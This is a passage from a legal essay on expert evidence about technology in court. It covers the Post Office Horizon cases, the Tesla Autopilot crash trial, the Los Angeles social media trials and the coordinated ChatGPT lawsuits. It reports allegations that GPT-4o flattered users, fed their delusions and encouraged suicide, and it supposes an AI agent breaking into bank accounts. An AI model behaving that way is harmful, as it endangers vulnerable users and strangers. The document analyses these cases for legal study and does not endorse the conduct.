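| Result | The court trusted Horizon | The court trusted Horizon | The court found serious faults |

A judge and a jury both got Horizon wrong, so replacing jurors with a judge would not have been enough. Having an expert was not enough for Misra either, because hers knew far less about the faults than the engineer on the other side. The claimants in 2019 had an expert, the logs, and lawyers with the time and money to use them. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, conclude that a party needs a realistic case and careful evidence from its experts and other witnesses.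 They were the winning barristers, but the outcome supports their conclusion.

That kind of opposition is expensive. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but about £46 million of that went on legal and funding costs, leaving only about £20,000 for each claimant. The government has since set up further compensation schemes.

Fraser sat in the Technology and Construction Court, a specialist part of the High Court whose judges regularly hear disputes about failed IT projects. His judgment shows that a judge can work through thousands of technical records, but it is weaker evidence that judges who have never handled a software case could do the same.

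An AI model could be harder to investigate than Fujitsu's software. Fujitsu's engineers could often trace a false shortfall to a particular fault, record it and correct the code. The developer in the bank case might have a log of every break-in and still be unable to identify what in the model caused them.

### The presumption that computers work properly

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not, which made it harder for subpostmasters to challenge the Post Office's Horizon system. Until its repeal took effect in 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission had recommended the repeal in 1997, as the Post Office had wanted.

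A defendant can in principle rebut the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available to anyone without access to the system. Subpostmasters had to find a fault before a court would doubt Horizon, but they needed Fujitsu's records to find one. Courts have also had trouble with their own software. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions that officials covered up a fault in the courts service's IT that caused evidence to disappear or appear lost.

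In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. Members of the House of Lords then tried to change it through the Victims and Courts Bill. One amendment, printed in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have brought back section 69. When peers debated the issue again on 10 March 2026, Lord Keen, a Conservative, said the need to remove the presumption was now clear, citing the Post Office scandal and the growing use of AI. Another peer quoted a letter from the minister saying that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German systems must meet formal test protocols.

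Lord Beamish asked the minister to pursue the matter through the rules for both civil and criminal courts, but complained in the same Hansard debate that the "absurdity" of the presumption remained. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that another minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". The presumption appears to still be in force as of early December 2026.

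Bringing back section 69 might not have prevented Misra's conviction. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a store detective familiar with a shop's tills could testify that they were working properly. By that standard, a Post Office prosecutor could probably have satisfied section 69 by calling Jenkins. A better rule would require the party relying on the software to disclose its known faults, so that the other side could question the witness about them.

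In the bank case, the presumption would mostly help the company if it relied on its logs to show what the agent had done. The account holders would then need some evidence that the logging software had failed. The presumption would not establish that the agent was safe, because a model can break into a bank account even when it runs exactly as its developer built it and the computer has no fault.

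### The Key Largo crash

In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla home through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He was pressing the accelerator and travelling at 62 miles per hour when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

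McGee admitted that he hadn't been watching the road. But the car's computer had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, and it didn't sound a warning or brake. Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective mainly because it did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention and because it worked on roads it was not designed for. In an earlier Autopilot trial, the driver had been drinking and the jury found for Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the Benavides case was the first Autopilot trial in which the victim was outside the car.

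The claimants had two main experts on the technology. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who reconstructs accidents, worked mostly from the car's data. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, focused on the overall safety of the design. Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida to exclude both, and she ruled on the request in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

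| Opinion | Moore | Cummings |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot did not monitor the driver well enough | Admitted | Admitted |
| Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads | Admitted | Admitted |
| The car detected obstacles but did not warn or brake | Admitted | Admitted |
| Tesla did not train drivers well enough | Excluded | Admitted, along with an opinion on warnings |
| Releasing unfinished "beta" software created a significant risk | Excluded | Tesla did not challenge her on this |

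### What the experts could say about driver monitoring

Autopilot checked that the driver was paying attention by measuring the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. A driver who ignored repeated warnings got a "strikeout", which turned Autopilot off for the rest of the drive. McGee had found that he could turn it back on by pulling over, putting the car in park and starting again. The car's data showed 23 strikeouts in the three months he had owned it, including one on the day of the crash. On average, he had Autopilot working again in two and a half minutes.

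Moore thought a one-week suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash, because McGee would either have been suspended that day or have been more careful under the threat of suspension. Tesla replied that a different rule would have changed the timing of the earlier strikeouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off. Bloom called this argument persuasive but left it to the jury, because an expert's opinion has to be reliable but doesn't have to be certain.

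Moore also relied on what he called an "empirical study": undocumented conversations with Tesla owners he did not identify. Bloom agreed with Tesla that this was hardly a study. She admitted the opinion anyway because an engineer may rely on experience, and she pointed out that Tesla had itself introduced a one-week suspension since the crash. Her reading of the Daubert test was generous. She acknowledged that the claimants had to show the opinion was admissible, but most of the decisions she cited for leaving weaknesses to the jury came before the 2023 amendment to Rule 702. Another judge might have asked first whether a few unrecorded conversations were sufficient data.

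Cummings argued that Tesla should have used a camera to watch the driver's face. She relied partly on federal crash investigators, who had concluded after an earlier death that force on the steering wheel was a "poor surrogate" for attention. Tesla objected that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel during the last 20 seconds, so a slow hands-off warning could not have mattered. Bloom thought this helped Cummings, because McGee had satisfied the sensor while looking for his phone, which was the weakness she had described.

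### What they could say about permitted roads

According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, was only for highways and limited-access roads. The road in Key Largo had two lanes, cross traffic, pedestrians and no central divider, but Autopilot still worked there. Moore used Tesla's documents to show that the car could identify the type of road it was on and that Tesla could have blocked Autopilot there. Both experts also cited the investigators' earlier recommendation that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

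Tesla answered that no industry standard required a block and that only General Motors had one in 2019, on a system that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Bloom held that following industry standards is evidence of a safe design but does not prove it, much as Judge Hand had held in a case about tugboats. Bloom left the jury to decide whether General Motors' system was a fair comparison.

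One of Cummings's examples deserved more scrutiny. She cited Ford's BlueCruise as another system confined to suitable roads, and the court's order put her statement in the past tense, as though it described 2019. Ford did not announce BlueCruise until 2021. The mistake probably made no difference to the ruling, because General Motors' system was enough to show that confining a system in this way was possible, but the same kind of mistake could matter a great deal in an AI case.

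Bloom excluded Moore's opinion on training because he had not explained what Tesla should have taught McGee or how it would have helped. Cummings supported a similar opinion with testimony from Tesla's own witnesses that the company offered no formal instruction, and with an internal survey in which 47 of 675 German drivers thought the car could drive itself. Bloom also excluded Moore's opinion on beta software because he had not said what "beta" meant at Tesla or why it was dangerous. When asked, he had answered that the opinion spoke for itself. An AI safety expert's opinion that a company "released the model too early" could be excluded for the same reason if the expert doesn't say what another month would have achieved.

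### Tests that resembled the crash

Bloom also examined the evidence of Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, who had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from the same model year to show that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. In one set of tests, the cars approached the back of a target at 25 miles per hour in daylight. Bloom excluded those results because McGee had hit the side of a car at about 60 miles per hour at night. She admitted two other sets, in which the cars approached the side of a vehicle at night at about McGee's speed.

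Federal courts call this requirement substantial similarity and apply it when a party uses a test to recreate an accident. In the bank case, if the company's expert reran the agent on an imitation bank to show that it was harmless, the judge could use the requirement to ask whether the agent had the same tools, instructions and internet access as on the day of the break-ins. Harrington's tests did not perfectly match the crash, because he had left the cars' driver-assistance systems off. The parties disagreed about how much of Autopilot was still working when McGee crashed, so Bloom planned to tell the jurors about the difference and let them decide whether it mattered.

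### The $243 million verdict

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and McGee, who had already settled, responsible for the rest. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

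Tesla asked for a new trial, arguing among other things that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Judge Bloom denied the request in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (quoted in Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

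Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which includes a brief that the Chamber, a business lobby, filed in July. In the brief, the Chamber objects to a legal duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the appeals court agrees, AI developers could cite the decision to defend testing that is no worse than their rivals'.

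The jury's view of the design has some independent support, because the US road safety regulator had concluded before the trial that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. It's much harder to know whether a better design would have saved Benavides. Both experts accepted that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. The jurors knew that a young woman had died, so hindsight bias may also have affected them.

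The experts gave this evidence without explaining how the car's neural networks recognised a Chevrolet. Florida law required them to show only that the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, not to design a better system. They relied on the car's data, Tesla's manual, a competitor's product and official reports by crash investigators. The account holders in the bank case could find close equivalents of the first three, but probably not of the investigators' reports, which gave both experts an independent source to cite. If the company's terms said that the agent was not suitable for banking but nothing stopped it from logging in to a bank, the account holders' expert could make much the same argument as Moore did about the road.

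### The social media experts in Los Angeles

The technical question in the Los Angeles social media cases was more about psychology than software. Young users and their parents sued the owners of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that the platforms had harmed the users' mental health. They had to prove both that the platforms can cause this kind of harm, known as general causation, and that they had harmed a particular claimant. The companies asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to exclude all 11 of the claimants' experts on general causation, including the psychologist Jean Twenge and Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineer.

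In *Social Media Cases* (2025), Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court admitted 10 of the 11 experts in an 87-page ruling on 22 September. One of the companies' main arguments relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for publishing what other people post. The companies said all of the opinions should be excluded because no expert could separate harm caused by a platform's features from harm caused by the posts. Kuhl found this argument too general. A jury could hold a company liable for a careless design if the design was a substantial factor in the harm, even if harmful posts also contributed.

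The companies also accused the experts of cherry-picking studies and drawing conclusions that went beyond the data. Kuhl considered that complaint one expert at a time, refusing to treat the experts as a group. She applied the *Sargon* test with guidance from two later California appeal decisions that are likely to matter in AI cases.

*Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024) concerned a railway worker who had died of a type of lymphoma after years of breathing diesel exhaust. No study had established that diesel exhaust causes that disease. An expert estimated that the worker's exposure would cause 2,864 to 3,875 extra cancers per million people, and concluded that it had probably caused his. The trial judge found too great a gap between the data and the expert's opinion. The appeals court disagreed. It held that an expert does not need a study that reaches the same conclusion, and that the first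 victims of a new hazard should not be barred from court because scientists haven't finished studying it.

The expert's figures come to less than 0.4 percent of the people exposed, which does not by itself show that exhaust probably caused one man's illness. The court left such doubts to the jury as long as the expert had a reasonable scientific explanation.

In the *Onglyza* cases (2023), about a diabetes drug, an appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert's testimony. The expert had relied on a single trial in which patients taking the drug were hospitalized for heart failure more often. The researchers had warned that the result could be a false positive and needed confirmation, and the expert admitted that it might be due to chance. He had also left out other studies in humans that found no such link.

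An AI safety expert in California could use *Garner* to answer the objection that nobody has yet published a study of a particular danger. California courts therefore seem more open to a young science than federal courts under the amended rule. *Onglyza* would still count against an expert who relied on one favourable benchmark, ignored the rest and could not rule out chance.

A young woman who had used the platforms since childhood brought the first of the cases to reach a verdict. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. On 25 March 2026 the jury found against the other two defendants, Meta and Google, and awarded $6 million. In June, Kuhl refused a new trial. The verdict decided only her claim, and the many other claimants in Los Angeles still need their own trials or settlements. Courts try a few such cases early partly to show both sides what juries make of the evidence.

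The verdict is weak evidence about the science. A civil jury in California needs only nine of its 12 members to agree, and it doesn't explain which experts it believed. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms young people in general, and the jury could be right or wrong about this woman whichever side of that debate is right.

### Finding out whether a verdict was right

These outcomes show that courts can reach decisions about complicated technology. The Horizon cases are the only ones where strong later evidence shows the courts were getting the answer wrong. That evidence exists because Fujitsu's logs survived and 555 claimants were able to force their disclosure. Without the group claim, Misra's and Castleton's cases might still look like examples of courts handling a difficult computer system well.

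The three episodes cannot give an error rate, because they are famous and people have looked much harder for mistakes in the Post Office cases than in ordinary lawsuits that depended on software. A claimant who loses for lack of technical evidence usually cannot find out later what that evidence would have shown.

If a developer keeps the model that caused the harm, researchers with better methods could test it again years after the trial. They might find out whether a test available at the time would have exposed the fault. In that respect, AI cases could be easier to check than McGee's, because nobody can replay his drive with a different warning system and see whether he looks up.

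### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The cases that most resemble a trial about an AI developer's safety testing are against OpenAI. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco County Superior Court approved the coordination of 12 California lawsuits over ChatGPT (*Order Re*, 2026). Most of them allege that the chatbot fed users' delusions or encouraged suicide. One concerns the death of someone who was not the user. First County Bank is suing for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his belief that she was plotting against him.

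The lawyers who asked for coordination represent seven of the claimants, and their petition covered eight cases. All eight concern GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In it, the lawyers allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails", and they blame features such as the model's memory, humanlike manner and tendency to agree with users.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, allege in their complaint that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week so that it could release GPT-4o before a competing Google product. They also allege that OpenAI tested the model mainly on isolated messages, whereas their son had talked to it for months. OpenAI denies responsibility and has blamed his death on misuse of ChatGPT.

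Some of OpenAI's public statements could help the claimants' experts. In May 2025 the company explained why it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too eager to please. It said it had no specific test for that tendency before release and had gone ahead although some testers felt the model was slightly off. That update was available for only a few days, so the admission may be relevant to only a few of the claims. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. An expert could ask when the company learned this and how many long conversations it had tested before release.

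OpenAI supported coordination, while Raine's parents and First County Bank opposed it. Coordination lets one judge settle disputes about evidence and experts for all the cases, and it spares witnesses from answering the same questions 12 times. The petition estimates that preparing the original eight cases would mean questioning at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. It also cites an earlier appeal in which a California court allowed about 600 breast implant claims to be coordinated. With this many people sharing the same technical questions, a judge would have good reason to appoint a neutral panel like Judge Pointer's.

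Coordination also delayed the lawsuits, because Murphy's order paused them until a judge was assigned to run them together and barred new motions about disclosure in the meantime. As of early December 2026, none of the coordinated cases appears to have a ruling on an expert or a fixed trial date. The ruling on Stuart Russell in *Musk v. Altman* dealt with the general risks of AI, so a judge in San Francisco may be the first to decide whether an expert can tell a jury that a developer tested a particular model too little.

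That expert will need access to the versions of GPT-4o in use when the deaths occurred. OpenAI changed the model several times and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the claimants will have to get those versions from the company, much as Coyne needed Fujitsu's logs.
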